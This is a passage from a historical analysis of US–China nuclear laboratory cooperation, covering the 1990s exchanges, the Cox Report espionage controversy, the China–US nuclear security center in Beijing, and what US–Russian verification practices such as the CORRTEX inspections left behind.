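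The laboratories held workshops from 1996 and began joint projects in 1997. Prindle's account, written in mid-1998, shows how far these had come.

| Project | Chinese partner | State of the work in mid-1998 |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration of how to secure nuclear material | China Academy of Engineering Physics and China Institute of Atomic Energy | In preparation |
| Computer models that trace radioactive material in the air back to its source | The academy's theoretical institute in Beijing | Two-year comparison under way |
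| Workshop on nuclear export controls | The academy | Held in August 1997 |
| System for tracking shipments of nuclear material | The academy | Agreed, to start in November 1998 |
| Study of seismic signals from mines in both countries | The academy and the Northwest Institute of Nuclear Technology | Both declined |

The export workshop shows what such a small program could do. American scientists explained how they help their government review export licenses and train customs officers. Eighteen Chinese scientists traveled 28 hours from Mianyang to attend. The Chinese government issued new rules on nuclear technology exports the same week. The workshop cannot have caused the rules, but the rules gave the scientists a new job to prepare for. An academy representative concluded that "the government has to listen to us." The US embassy considered the workshop its only way into the military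 side of China's nuclear program.

The main event was the demonstration near Beijing. Prindle expected it in July 1998, but Hecker, writing afterward, dates it to a week in June. The Chinese provided the room, the nuclear material and the instruments for measuring it. The Americans provided sensors, a display for alarms and entry controls, and accounting software. The two teams showed Chinese officials how the parts of a security system fit together.

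In late 1998 the program's American steering committee identified the next steps. They included using one of the techniques at a Chinese reactor fuel plant, and joint seismic work to verify the 1996 Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, which bans all nuclear explosions. Neither step had begun when the cooperation stopped. The program had taught verification methods, but it had not let either country check the other's claims.

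### The informant, the committee and Wen Ho Lee

In 1995 an informant walked into a CIA office in Taiwan with a classified Chinese document that contained information about the W88, the warhead on American Trident submarine missiles. According to Hecker, the informant's material covered seven American warheads in all. Notra Trulock, the head of counterintelligence at the Energy Department, became convinced that Chinese spies had exploited lax security at the laboratories, and the department opened an investigation called Kindred Spirit. President Bill Clinton's national security adviser heard about the case in April 1996, and Clinton heard about it in July 1997.

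In June 1998 the House created the Cox committee to find out whether American satellite companies had helped China improve its missiles. The companies' engineers had helped explain why Chinese rockets carrying their satellites had failed. In October the committee extended its inquiry to the weapons laboratories, and Trulock became a star witness.

The committee finished its classified report on January 3, 1999, and released a public version on May 25. It claimed that China had stolen design information on the neutron bomb and on every warhead then deployed on American ballistic missiles, and judged that this gave China design information on a par with that of the United States. It also said that security at the laboratories did not meet even minimal standards.

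On March 6, 1999, *The New York Times* reported that China had stolen nuclear secrets from Los Alamos and that the FBI suspected a Chinese American scientist there. Two days later the government announced that it had fired Wen Ho Lee, a Los Alamos scientist, for serious security violations. Prosecutors charged him that December with moving large amounts of restricted information to an easily accessible computer. They did not charge him with giving it to China, but they persuaded a judge to hold him in solitary confinement without bail. Lee eventually pleaded guilty to one felony count of mishandling restricted information, and the judge released him with an apology.

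The *Times* later published a long note admitting that its coverage had lacked balance and had trusted government sources too much. Hecker's text dates the note to January 2000, but his footnote cites the newspaper's page of September 26, 2000, which is better evidence of the date. Even so, Hecker calls Lee's security violations egregious and says they went on for years while the FBI was watching him.

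Two assessments of the espionage claims also appeared in 1999. In April the government released American intelligence agencies' findings on the damage to national security, which a panel led by Admiral David Jeremiah had reviewed. In December a group at Stanford University published a detailed critique of the Cox Report (Johnston, Panofsky and colleagues (1999), in *The Cox Committee Report*). The group knew the subject well but was not neutral. One author, Marco Di Capua, handled Chinese affairs for the arms control group at Livermore, one of the laboratories in the exchange, and the editor, Michael May, had directed Livermore.

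### Did China obtain secrets by espionage?

The evidence of Chinese espionage is strong. According to Hecker's summary of the Jeremiah findings, spying had given China classified information, including at least basic design information on several modern American warheads, notably the W88. The information had probably sped up China's weapons program by helping designers concentrate on the most promising approaches. The panel thought China had more likely used it to guide its own designs than to copy American ones.

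The finding is narrower than the committee's. The panel had not yet seen any improvement in China's deployed forces that came from stolen data. Even the intelligence agencies could not establish the full extent of the losses. Johnston and colleagues quote the agencies admitting that they did not know whether China had obtained any weapon blueprints.

The Stanford group was more skeptical than the panel. It pointed out that the public version of the Cox Report relied on one informant whose origin and sponsor were unclear, though it conceded that classified evidence might exist. It also argued that stolen information was very unlikely to give China a new generation of warheads without nuclear tests. This objection is weaker than it seems because China kept testing until July 1996. Information that reached China before the informant appeared in 1995 could have helped with its last tests, which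 it used to develop smaller and lighter warheads.

The committee also made factual errors. It said that the United States had never deployed a neutron bomb, when it had deployed three kinds. It gave one Chinese missile a range of 7,500 miles in one place and 4,871 in another, apparently after confusing kilometers with miles. These mistakes are a reason not to rely on the committee's judgment where it gave no evidence, though they do not bear directly on whether China stole warhead designs.

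### Were the laboratories the source?

The informant's document could show that China had classified information, but not who had leaked it. Many people had legal access to nuclear secrets, and the committee did not explain why the leak must have come from a laboratory.

Security at the laboratories did have serious weaknesses. A presidential advisory panel under former senator Warren Rudman found that the Energy Department, which ran the laboratories, had a dismal record of resisting security measures. Lee was able to move a large amount of restricted information to an accessible computer, and others might have done the same. These weaknesses made a leak possible, but prosecutors never showed that Lee had given anything to China, and Hecker writes that nobody has proved the accusations of Chinese espionage at Los Alamos in nearly thirty years.

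Hecker's point deserves some weight because investigators searched very hard. But it does not clear the laboratories, since a successful spy would have left the same record, and Hecker ran Los Alamos for part of the period in question. The source of the W88 information is still publicly unknown.

### Did secrets pass through the exchange program?

The Cox Committee came close to saying that the exchanges had leaked secrets. It wrote that visits and conferences let Chinese scientists meet Americans outside official sessions and made it easier to target American weapon designers. Di Capua (1999), in *The Cox Report and the US*, quotes these passages and takes them to mean that secrets passed to China through the exchanges. But the committee described an opportunity to collect secrets, not a particular leak. Wolfgang Panofsky, another member of the Stanford group, acknowledged that the committee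 had not tied any specific loss to the exchanges.

The W88 information in the informant's document cannot have come from the workshops or the joint projects, because he delivered the document in 1995 and the workshops began in 1996. This is the best evidence in the program's defense. The topics also make a leak during formal sessions unlikely, since computer models of the atmosphere and the labeling of plutonium containers reveal nothing about how a warhead works.

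The earlier contacts are harder to rule out as a source. Chinese weapon scientists visited Los Alamos in 1984, 1988 and February 1994, before the informant appeared. No published evidence links these visits to the W88. But the intelligence agencies listed contact with American scientists among the ways China might have obtained information, along with espionage, publications and its own research. They concluded that "the relative contribution of each cannot be determined."

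The committee and the Jeremiah panel both called for an assessment of the risks and benefits of laboratory exchanges. The committee complained that the government had never definitively weighed them, and the panel noted that contacts could help with weapon safety and nonproliferation. Hecker presents the panel's request as advice not to abandon scientific contacts, which goes slightly further than the request itself. Chinese agencies had already begun canceling joint activities in February 1999, two months before the government released the panel's findings.

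### What each side learned by legitimate contact

The clearest American gain was information about the Lop Nur tunnels. Pan noted in The Foreign Service Journal (2026) that this information improved American estimates of Chinese yields. Even a small error about the rock matters, because in Evernden and Marsh's formula for Nevada, an error of 0.1 in magnitude changes the calculated yield by about a third.

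Chinese officials came to see that even an unclassified project could reveal military secrets, and they declined a joint study of seismic signals from mines in China and the United States. The study was meant to help monitors of the test ban distinguish mining from nuclear explosions. The Northwest Institute of Nuclear Technology, which had conducted and analyzed China's tests, feared that the data could help Americans work out the yields of past explosions. The fear was reasonable, because records of ordinary blasts could have helped Americans work out the geological correction needed to estimate those yields.

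Americans also learned who ran China's weapons program and how it worked. In the 1980s a second generation of scientists, trained in China and the Soviet Union, was taking over from founders who had studied in the West, and American specialists did not know these successors until they met them.

China's gains are harder to identify, though those in nuclear security are fairly concrete. By July 1994 five Chinese specialists had completed long stays at American laboratories to study safeguards, and they went on to set up accounting for nuclear material at China's two nuclear power plants. Hecker believes that cooperation greatly improved security at all Chinese nuclear sites. But in the same paper he says he does not know how much of the later work the weapons complex adopted, because Americans lost direct contact with it in 1999. His claim is therefore much better supported for civilian sites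 than for military ones.

He thinks China gained most from learning how Americans organize weapons research. In his view, the Chinese visitors cared less about particular designs, which go out of date, than about how a laboratory recruits scientists and tests its computer models against experiments. The China Academy of Engineering Physics has since built research facilities much like the American ones. It also opened its own graduate school, which had 1,266 students by the end of 2021.

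The exchange probably explains only a small part of the resemblance. The Americans had published descriptions of their approach to maintaining weapons without testing, thousands of Chinese students had attended American universities, and the academy was also working with Russian weapons institutes. Most of the construction came after contact with the American weapons laboratories ended.

The satellite case gives a little independent support for the idea that methods can matter more than facts. The Stanford group doubted that the companies' technical advice had done much for China's missiles. It thought Chinese engineers might benefit more from having watched Westerners investigate a failure rigorously and objectively, and an example like that can't be classified.

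If Hecker is right, the program exposed more than his defense of it suggests. Knowledge of how to run a good weapons laboratory is useful for decades, and rules against discussing warhead designs do not protect it. The United States may still have gained more from the visits, because it had known so little about the Chinese program.

### The rules for visitors

Before 1999, the main way to protect secrets was to keep open research separate from classified work. Los Alamos had kept some research outside its classified areas since the Second World War. When a delegation of Chinese energy officials visited in June 1979, the laboratory briefed them on solar and geothermal power and kept them away from sensitive buildings. One of its open facilities, a particle accelerator, received about 1,000 outside users a year, and by the late 1980s they included Chinese physicists.

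The 1990s exchange had stricter rules because the visitors came from a weapons program. The six-agency group approved each topic before scientists could discuss it. Counterintelligence staff took part throughout, and the US embassy in Beijing had to approve all activities. These rules controlled what people talked about in meetings, but they could do little to stop an employee with a security clearance from giving secrets away, since the employee could do that without a foreign delegation visiting.

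Johnston and colleagues criticize both the Cox committee and the Rudman panel for not separating leaks from deliberate betrayal. Limits on visitors reduce the opportunities for a leak, but preventing betrayal depends mostly on whom the government clears for access. Expert reviews had repeatedly advised the Energy Department to protect the few truly sensitive secrets very strictly instead of loosely restricting a great deal of information that was already public.

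After the Cox Report, American policy moved toward broader restrictions. In 1999 Congress created the National Nuclear Security Administration, a partly independent agency within the Energy Department, to run the weapons complex. Government agencies and members of Congress strongly discouraged contact with Chinese scientists. The Stanford group feared that proposals to restrict foreign exchanges in general would damage the security work in Russia and make it harder to recruit good scientists. It also warned that the Cox committee had put foreign and Asian-born staff under suspicion by treating nearly all Chinese visitors as potential spies.

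By 2004 both sides accepted that they could not copy the informal style of the Russian program. Hecker's team at Los Alamos proposed a slow process of listing the benefits, the risks and the ways to reduce those risks for each subject. Hu Side, a former head of the China Academy of Engineering Physics, told Hecker that government officials would have to play a key role.

### General Qian's two conditions

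Hu wanted to resume the work. When he met Hecker in Beijing in January 2004, Hu was particularly interested in preventing nuclear terrorism at the 2008 Olympic Games. But China had officially suspended cooperation, and General Qian Shaojun, who was in charge of nuclear weapons research and production, wanted a letter from a senior American official. Linton Brooks, the head of the National Nuclear Security Administration, had already sent one in late 2003, but Qian wanted a new letter that also said the past cooperation had been legal and had benefited both countries.

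Brooks tried several times in 2005 and 2006. He got the Bush administration to agree that the cooperation had been legal, but he could not overcome the belief, which Hecker traces to the Cox Report, that it could not have benefited the United States. In the end he told Hecker that the Chinese would just have to get over it.

The damage the accusations had done in China helps explain Qian's insistence. According to Hu, many Chinese people had believed the accusations. Scientists who had spent their careers building China's weapons found that the public, and even some relatives and friends, thought they had copied American designs. The government held a gala and gave the scientists medals. Qian and Hu had suffered personally, so the letter mattered to their reputations. Hecker is the only source for the two conditions and for Hu's explanation, but both fit the Chinese decision to stop the exchange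 as soon as the accusations appeared.

Some cooperation continued after the dispute. American laboratories worked with Chinese civilian agencies, and before the Olympics they improved security at 11 facilities holding radioactive material. The two governments later built the nuclear security center in Beijing. But scientists from the weapons academy mostly did not take part, and their superiors told them not to use the term "lab-to-lab".

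The academy also had less to gain from a security program than the Americans hoped. Hu told Hecker that only about 100 of its 20,000 employees worked on guarding and accounting for nuclear material or on related subjects. The others' main job was to maintain China's weapons, so the academy preferred joint research in basic science, which Washington had refused in 1994. Even if Brooks had sent the letter Qian wanted, the two sides would still have had to agree on what to work on together.

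After moving to Stanford University in 2005, Hecker partly replaced the exchanges with workshops outside the government program. For more than a decade, he and Chinese weapon scientists met there to discuss nuclear terrorism and North Korea's bomb tests. Barack Obama said in 2008 that he supported resuming laboratory exchanges, but his administration did not provide the letter either. In 2014 the physicist Hui Zhang proposed starting again with less sensitive work that both countries considered useful, according to Nextgov's *U.S.-China Nuclear Security Exchanges Hampered by Lingering Suspicions* (2014). As of July 2026, Hecker wrote that direct cooperation between the weapons laboratories had not recovered.

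### "Containment Breach"

Two House committees, one on the Chinese Communist Party and one on intelligence, have since made a related accusation in their report *Containment Breach*. They claim the Energy Department failed to secure its research and allowed collaborations through which China used work funded by American taxpayers to advance its military and technology. Hecker says the report sounds alarmingly like the Cox Report.

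The Cox committee's main charge was theft, which would mean that somebody broke the law. The newer charge is mostly about collaboration that the department allowed, so it could be true even if every scientist obeyed the rules. Better counterintelligence would not solve that problem.

Hecker's reply is mainly about strategy. He agrees that the United States should protect the technologies in which it still leads and that engagement with China requires caution. But he argues that China has already risen, so the United States has to keep improving its own technology instead of concentrating on slowing China down. He does not dispute particular collaborations described in the report, so his reply is a reasonable objection to cutting off contact altogether, but it does not settle whether the department should have allowed those projects.

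## What did the nuclear security center in Beijing do, and what did it leave out?

The center trains the people who guard, measure and keep records of nuclear material, and it tests the equipment they use. China and the United States built it together on an empty field outside Beijing, so neither had to show the other a working nuclear plant. They left out China's military, which holds most of the country's weapons-usable material and all of its weapons. The center also gives neither government a way to check the other's stockpile.

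### Back through civilian agencies

China's weapon scientists mostly stayed away after the Cox Report, but US and Chinese civilian agencies could still cooperate under a 1997 agreement between their governments on peaceful uses of nuclear technology. *Technical Cooperation in U.S. – China Relations* (Pregenzer, 2011) describes how the agreement let the US Energy Department and Chinese agencies work together on export controls and on guarding and accounting for nuclear material. In January 2004, Energy Secretary Spencer Abraham signed an agreement with China on countering nuclear terrorism.

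In May 2005 Los Alamos led a technology demonstration at the China Institute of Atomic Energy, where the laboratories had held their 1998 demonstration. The Americans again showed how to combine physical protection and accounting in one system. Linton Brooks attended the opening with the chairman of the China Atomic Energy Authority (CAEA), which regulates nuclear material. Pregenzer, a scientist at Sandia, writes that the two countries also jointly evaluated security at two of the institute's facilities and installed a test field for outdoor sensors. American specialists therefore assessed real Chinese sites, although only civilian ones.

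The 2008 Olympic Games in Beijing gave China a reason to go further. Terrorists might steal radioactive material from a hospital or factory and scatter it with ordinary explosives. Such material cannot cause a nuclear explosion and reveals nothing about a weapon, so rivals could easily discuss it. According to Hecker, his Chinese colleagues said at first that nuclear terrorism was not a problem in China. They changed their minds after several visits and workshops, which covered the September 11 attacks and the nuclear material that the Soviet Union had left behind at Semipalatinsk.

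Hecker says the two countries improved security at 11 facilities on eight sites, which held 7 million curies of radioactive material. A hospital machine for treating cancer typically holds a few thousand curies. Pregenzer counts seven sites, possibly because the two defined a site differently. Hecker says workers also removed thousands of radiation sources from 13 other sites.

Pacific Forum's *The Pilot*, which summarizes a project with American, Chinese and other Asian experts, supports the idea that the Olympics mattered. The experts found that China had paid much more attention to nuclear security since the Games. They also found that cooperation was easier to build on security than on nonproliferation, although many Chinese still saw the Cox Report as an obstacle.

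In April 2010 President Obama held the first Nuclear Security Summit, where China and several other countries promised to build training centers. American and Chinese officials signed the agreement for the Beijing center during President Hu Jintao's visit to Washington in January 2011. That week they also signed an agreement for a school in Qinhuangdao, about 300 kilometers east of Beijing, that would train customs officers to detect radiation (Feder (2011), in *US—China nuclear cooperation*).

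### Who built it and who paid

Pregenzer had expected construction to begin in 2012, but it began in December 2013, and the center opened on March 18, 2016. China paid 65 percent of the cost and the United States 35 percent, according to *Nuclear training center on display* (Dong, 2016) in the state newspaper *China Daily*. The Chinese authorities called the center the largest nuclear program the two governments had directly funded (*China-U.S. Nuclear Security Center Starts Operation*, China-US Focus, 2016).

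The best check on these press reports is an overview of the collaboration between the China Atomic Energy Authority (CAEA) and the US Energy Department, written jointly by American and Chinese project staff (Yaegle, Marlow and colleagues, 2016). It doesn't give the cost shares, but the division of labor it describes is consistent with China paying most of the cost. The State Nuclear Security Technology Center (SNSTC), a body under the CAEA, had to build, run and maintain the site. The Americans supplied measuring instruments and certified reference materials, which are samples of precisely known composition used to calibrate the instruments. They also helped write the courses and, at first, teach them.

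Energy Secretary Ernest Moniz said that five American laboratories took part. Sandia National Laboratories' *Labs helps support physical protection system to train future nuclear security experts* lists four (Sandia, Los Alamos, Oak Ridge and Pacific Northwest) and the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency, which may be the fifth participant Moniz had in mind. Lawrence Livermore, which had worked with China's weapons academy in the 1990s, is not on the list.

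### What people learn there

| Part of the center | What people do there |
|---|---|
| Mock processing facility | Practice guarding and accounting for nuclear material in an imitation plant |
| Analytical laboratory | Measure the uranium and plutonium in samples |
| Environmental test laboratory | Expose security equipment to heat, dust, salt, vibration and electrical interference |
| Shooting range and tactical area | Practice shooting in simulated weather, then clear rooms of people playing attackers |
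| Physical protection test area | Test fences, sensors and other barriers |

*SNSTC's Practice in Training and Human Capacity Building*, by Chen and Liu, describes most of these facilities in detail. The project staff's account confirms the mock plant, the analytical laboratory, the equipment tests and the firing range.

Sandia advised on the security system for the mock plant. Under its method, the security works if, once an alarm has gone off, the intruders need longer to finish the theft than the guards need to reach them. Suppose thieves need 12 minutes to cut the fence, cross the yard, open the vault and leave with the material, while the guards need 8 minutes to arrive. An alarm on the fence gives the guards four minutes to spare. If the only working alarm is on the vault, and the thieves need 5 more minutes at that point, the guards arrive three minutes too late. A stronger vault door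 or a better fence sensor would fix the problem, and planners can use the calculation to find the cheaper one.

This method is safe to teach to anyone, but the times for a real plant would show a thief where to break in. American instructors could use the mock plant to teach the calculation with invented numbers, while the Chinese kept the real ones to themselves.

Some instruments in the center's analytical laboratory use up a small sample to get a very precise result, and others measure gamma rays and neutrons from outside the sample. American and Russian engineers measured the same kinds of radiation from plutonium, but hid the measurements behind an information barrier. The Beijing instruments need no barrier, because the laboratory's staff also decide which samples to bring in and can leave out any that are secret.

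### How many people it trained

When the center opened, CAEA chairman Xu Dazhe said it could train about 2,000 people a year. Chen and Liu, who work for SNSTC, wrote in late 2019 that it had held 150 courses and workshops for more than 3,500 people since 2016, about 30 percent of them from abroad. The center had been open for about three and a half years by then, so this works out to about 1,000 people a year, half the stated capacity, and an average class of 23. The true rate may be lower, because elsewhere in the paper they seem to count from SNSTC's founding in 2011.

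Gaspar's early 2020 article for the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), *China's Nuclear Security Technology Centre supports international training efforts*, gives a lower figure of just over 3,000 people, including 800 foreigners. The figure is probably lower because Gaspar counts people who completed national and regional courses, whereas Chen and Liu include workshops and other activities.

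In July 2026 a CAEA official said that China had trained nearly 4,000 professionals from 72 countries in nuclear security, according to Global Times' *IAEA review team recognizes comprehensive improvements in China's nuclear security regime*. This figure is hard to compare with the earlier ones because it may or may not include Chinese trainees. If it covers only foreigners, the number of foreign trainees had grown to about four times the 2019 total. If it includes Chinese trainees, the total had barely grown in more than six years, although that period included the pandemic.

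These figures all come from the organizations that run or support the center, and they measure attendance. They don't show whether security improved, since a guard may pass a course in Beijing and return to a plant with no money for a new alarm. It is easier to credit the cooperation with reducing danger in the case of a research reactor. In 2015 China finished converting the reactor from uranium suitable for a bomb to a less enriched fuel, which left less material worth stealing.

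### What each side let the other see

The choice of site did the most to limit what each side exposed. An American who worked at the center for a year would learn a good deal about how China trains its guards but would never enter a building that held secrets. Likewise, Chinese trainees could use the center without visiting an American laboratory.

The partners were civilian too. SNSTC ran the site, and its main technical support came from the China Institute of Atomic Energy, which has done no weapons research since 1970. The CAEA regulates both civilian and military material, so it was also a possible route for good practice to reach the military.

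The project staff do not say that they designed the center to limit what a rival could learn, so that motive is an inference. Training centers in other countries have similar mock facilities because instructors cannot let beginners practice on real plutonium. Zhang (2016), in *Towards Deeper U.S.-China Nuclear Security Cooperation*, also mentions that Chinese technicians visited American facilities to see how they guard and account for material. These visits and the 2005 evaluations suggest that China and the United States were willing to open some real sites, as long as they were not Chinese military ones.

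The equipment posed a small risk. Instruments that measure plutonium for a training course can also measure it for a weapons program, and the United States could not control how SNSTC used them. But China had tested its first nuclear weapon in 1964 and must have been able to measure its own plutonium long before 2016, so the instruments probably added little to what it could already do.

The arrangement also avoided the worst problem of the Russian program, where Washington had paid for security work in buildings its staff could not enter. In Beijing the Americans could see everything they had paid for, but they could not see whether the people trained there used the lessons at their own plants.

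### The military sector

Hui Zhang, a researcher at Harvard University, wrote two weeks after the opening that the two countries had made remarkable progress in every area of nuclear security except the military one, which "arguably matters most." China's defense laboratories and military facilities had not formally taken part, although some individuals from nuclear institutions had reportedly joined workshops. By his account, the two governments had not discussed direct cooperation on the security of military material since 1999.

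He saw the obstacle as purely political, because Washington would not give Beijing the statement it wanted about the 1990s exchange. He recommended restarting the exchange and letting each country visit the other's military nuclear sites, beginning with the less sensitive ones. Three years later, Zhang (2019) argued that work with civilians could bring the military sector only limited benefits unless Americans knew its problems.

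His argument about where the danger lies is strong, since thieves who want a bomb would look for weapons-grade material, and most of it is in military hands. But the obstacle may not have been purely political. The visits he proposed would have shown Americans how well China protects its weapons, which would help a thief or an enemy planning an attack. A Chinese general could have refused the visits even if Washington had sent a generous letter about the past.

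The military sector may still have gained something at second hand, since Hecker writes that its facilities benefited from working with China's civilian institute.

### Why training verifies nothing

Neither government made claims at the Beijing center about its nuclear material or weapons for the other to check. Neither asked the other for figures such as the size of China's plutonium stock or the number of American warheads in storage. An instructor can tell whether a trainee counted the imitation material correctly, but the result does not show what is in a real vault.

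China and the United States could also have used the center to test ways of monitoring arms control. Pregenzer pointed out in 2011 that the facilities planned for Beijing closely resembled those Sandia used for such tests. She suggested that the two countries could develop monitoring methods together and test them at the center.

Sandia's work with VNIIA, the Russian weapons institute, was a recent model for this. VNIIA engineers used only Russian technology to develop an automatic system for tracking warheads in storage and in transit, and they built a facility to simulate real operations. Sandia's specialists evaluated the design and the test results with them. The project stopped in December 2008, shortly before a planned test of the complete system, so even the Russian version was not tried on a real warhead.

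A similar project in Beijing could have started without either side revealing secrets, because engineers could have practiced on dummy warheads. But China had no treaty with the United States that limited its warheads, and the two countries weren't negotiating one, so neither urgently needed the method.

### Ten years after the opening

When the center opened, Moniz expected the American laboratories to keep working with China on training and technology. Sandia employees also predicted that their working relationship with SNSTC would last long after the opening.

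American law made part of this cooperation harder. The Pentagon may spend money from its threat reduction program in China only in two installments a year, and must report to Congress at least 15 days beforehand, according to PolicyRisk's *Limitation on availability of funds for Cooperative Threat Reduction activities*. In each report, it must state whether China has taken major steps to stop a particular person's proliferation activities. Funding for a training course could therefore depend on an unrelated proliferation case. The law does not cover the Energy Department, which led the American work at the center, so it cannot explain the whole decline.

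By 2026 official work had largely ended. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American nonprofit, says that strategic competition has "derailed" official engagement on nuclear security (NTI 2026). Simon Thorpe, a fellow who writes for NTI, thinks it would be exceedingly difficult for the two countries to build a similar center today. In July 2026 the CAEA still listed the United States among the countries with which it has a formal arrangement for nuclear security cooperation, but such an arrangement can remain listed after visits have stopped.

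NTI and Thorpe both say American officials stopped working at the Beijing center because of the wider quarrel between the governments, not because of a leak there. Limiting exposure seems to have prevented the kind of scandal that ended the laboratory exchange, but it did not keep officials working together once relations soured. The design may also have made the cooperation easier to give up, because the Americans lost contact with Chinese colleagues when they left but no information that a treaty depended on. The Joint Verification Experiment, by contrast, supplied measurements that each government wanted from the other, and the visits to Lop Nur taught Americans about Chinese test tunnels.

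China lost little in practical terms, because it owned the site and could teach the courses itself. In September 2019 the IAEA made SNSTC a collaborating center for testing radiation detectors and security systems. The agency has also reviewed China's nuclear security, in 2017 and over 12 days in 2026. According to the CAEA, the second team found comprehensive improvements. These reviews come closer to an outside check than anything the Americans did at the center. However, they are advisory and take place at China's invitation, and the published summary covers power reactors, not weapons.

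Americans still visit the center through a Track II dialogue, a meeting of experts who do not represent their governments. NTI, SNSTC and the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association have held the dialogue several times since 2018, and they met at the center on July 28 and 29, 2026. The Chinese side was closer to official, since SNSTC is part of a government agency and its deputy director gave one of the opening speeches.

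The participants discussed using AI to invent more realistic attack scenarios and to keep better track of nuclear material in transit. They also considered AI-driven cyberattacks and the danger of staff relying too much on a model. Thorpe reports they agreed that humans must stay involved at every stage when nuclear facilities use AI, and that the IAEA should have the money and authority to govern its use. Both delegations said armies should never attack nuclear facilities.

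These are broad principles, and the participants could not commit either government to them. In 2020, Brad Roberts, a specialist at Livermore, studied other unofficial nuclear dialogues between the two countries. According to Hecker's summary, the dialogues helped each side understand the other's terms and fears but led to no lasting change in policy. Roberts recommended clearer support from officials and more attention to practical measures for reducing risk.

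## Did any of the programs leave lasting habits of verification?

The United States and Russia inspected each other's weapons for about thirty years, with one gap, but that habit came from their missile treaties, not from any of the four programs. Inspectors used the rules that grew out of the 1988 experiment at least once, and probably twice, before nuclear testing stopped. Cooperation with China left neither country with a practice of checking the other.

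Four checks help to distinguish a habit of verification from a single successful event. Did the two sides use the practice again after the first occasion? Did it survive a political break, such as the fall of a government or a serious quarrel? Did it extend beyond objects that neither side minded showing? Could either side act on what it found, for example by formally accusing the other of cheating? A practice that fails the last check may still be informative, but a government that dislikes the findings can ignore them.

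### The cables after 1988

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty (TTBT) and its new protocol came into force on December 11, 1990. Officials began carrying them out within days, according to a history of the US On-Site Inspection Agency hosted online by the Federation of American Scientists. Each government listed its planned tests above 35 kilotons. The other could inspect these tests, but could use its cables only on those above 50 kilotons.

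The United States listed two tests in Nevada for 1991, and the Soviet Union said it would monitor both. Specialists from the two countries met in Washington in February and March to schedule the first visit, and again in June to schedule the second. The Soviet team had to ship tons of cable and metal tubing, all of which was inspected before going on to the test site.

In late June, 23 Soviet inspectors arrived in Nevada to watch the drilling. A month later 18 of them went home, and five stayed to watch the Americans lower the device and fill the hole. They were still there in August, when hardliners in Moscow failed to overthrow Gorbachev. The five left on September 10, and the United States set off the explosion, code-named Hoya, four days later. According to a Federation of American Scientists history, the Soviet team then returned, collected its recordings and signed the inspection reports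 with the senior American escort.

A second use is likely but harder to confirm. *Operation JULIN*, an account of the last American test series, calls the Junction explosion of March 26, 1992, a "treaty verification test". It gives the yield only as between 20 and 150 kilotons and does not name the team that measured it. If Junction was the second test that the specialists had prepared for in June 1991, the inspectors represented Russia, because the Soviet Union had broken up three months before the explosion.

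No American team used the protocol on a Soviet test. Gorbachev announced in June 1991 that the Soviet Union would conduct two tests near Semipalatinsk later that year, and the United States said it would send inspectors. The inspection agency's history attributes the cancellation to the one-year moratorium that Gorbachev declared in October. But van der Vink and Paine write that Kazakhstan permanently closed the Semipalatinsk site in August, so the planned explosion probably had no site by the time the moratorium began.

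The last American test, on September 23, 1992, yielded less than 20 kilotons, too little for the protocol to apply. The United States is still a party to the 1974 treaty, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Tests*, but nobody has had a reason to use its measurement rules for 34 years.

The Hoya inspection shows that the practice could continue while one of the two governments was falling apart. Relations between Moscow and Washington were improving at the time, however, so this was a milder trial than it sounds. The protocol also moved inspectors' cables out of the hole that held the device, so it did not bring them closer to the weapon. The protocol does well on the last check because it was part of a ratified treaty, and a reading far above 150 kilotons would have been evidence of a violation.

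### What the 1996 treaty inherited

The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty of 1996 bans all nuclear explosions, so it does not use CORRTEX, which works only on announced tests. The treaty relies on seismology to detect underground explosions, the approach the Reagan administration had resisted.

American and Soviet scientists had already started building a network for this purpose. In April 1988, four months before the Nevada explosion, a consortium of American universities and the US Geological Survey set up a joint program with the Soviet Academy of Sciences. By 1993, van der Vink and Paine report, 11 of its stations were running in the former Soviet Union and crews were installing seven more. A similar number of American stations sent data to Russia. Van der Vink worked for the consortium, so his enthusiasm is unsurprising, but the stations had by then kept running through the breakup of the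 Soviet Union. They are a better example of a lasting practice than the cables, though the Joint Verification Experiment (JVE) contributed little to them.

The 1996 treaty also provides for on-site inspections. According to the CTBTO, the organization in Vienna that prepares for them, up to 40 experts would search a suspicious site for signs of a nuclear explosion. The Soviet team in Nevada had a different job, which was to measure an explosion that the United States had announced months ahead.

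People and places connect these inspections to 1988 more clearly than technology does. From October 19 to 24, 1998, American and Russian specialists rehearsed a test-ban inspection on paper at Snezhinsk, the laboratory that had led the Soviet side of the JVE. According to *Lessons Learned from the First U.S./Russian Federation Joint Tabletop Exercise*, they wanted to see how an inspection team would work and find treaty provisions that the two countries might read differently. The CTBTO has since taken about 50 experts from more than 30 countries to the old Nevada test site to learn what traces an underground explosion leaves.

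None of this has led to a real inspection, because no government can request one until the treaty is in force. The United States was the first to sign it, in September 1996, but the Senate rejected it in 1999, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Testing and Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (CTBT) Timeline*. In 2023 Russia withdrew its ratification to match the American position. The monitoring network operates anyway, so governments can still learn of seismic events.

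### How cooperation with Russia ended

The laboratory programs shrank for about ten years before they stopped. In a memo for PONARS Eurasia, an academic network that studies Russia and its neighbors, Alla Kassianova lists the agreements that lapsed. She worked on the book Hecker edited about the programs and hoped to see them revived.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2005 | Russia lets the Warhead Safety and Security Exchange, in force since 1995, expire |
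| June 2013 | Russia says it will not renew the agreement behind the Nunn-Lugar program; the remaining projects move under a 2003 agreement on nuclear cleanup |
| September 2013 | The two governments sign a new agreement on nuclear and energy research, which then goes unused |
| End of 2014 | A ceremony outside Sarov marks the end of the agreement on material protection, control and accounting (MPC&A) |
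| July 2015 | The center that funded civilian work for weapon scientists announces that it will close its Moscow office |

Political relations collapsed in the middle of this sequence. Hecker writes that after the Ukraine crisis began in February 2014, both governments refused to authorize meetings between their weapon scientists and kept them from attending each other's conferences. Washington was still willing to cooperate on nuclear security but withheld approval for work on science and nuclear energy. Moscow wanted to cooperate on science and energy but no longer wanted Americans working on the security of its nuclear complex. Hecker thinks both countries needed all of this cooperation, but each government treated the parts the other wanted as a favor.

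The same disagreement had been weakening the programs for years, so the quarrel over Ukraine probably only sped up their end. By then Russia could also afford to refuse. It had accepted American money for guards and inventories when its laboratories could not pay their staff.

The laboratory agreements set out what the two sides might do together and who could visit, and each ran out or lapsed when one side lost interest. American auditors could complain about a closed building, and the Energy Department could withhold payment, but the agreements did not oblige Russia to accept inspections. Ending the work therefore broke no promise to let Americans verify anything.

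### Inspections with legal force

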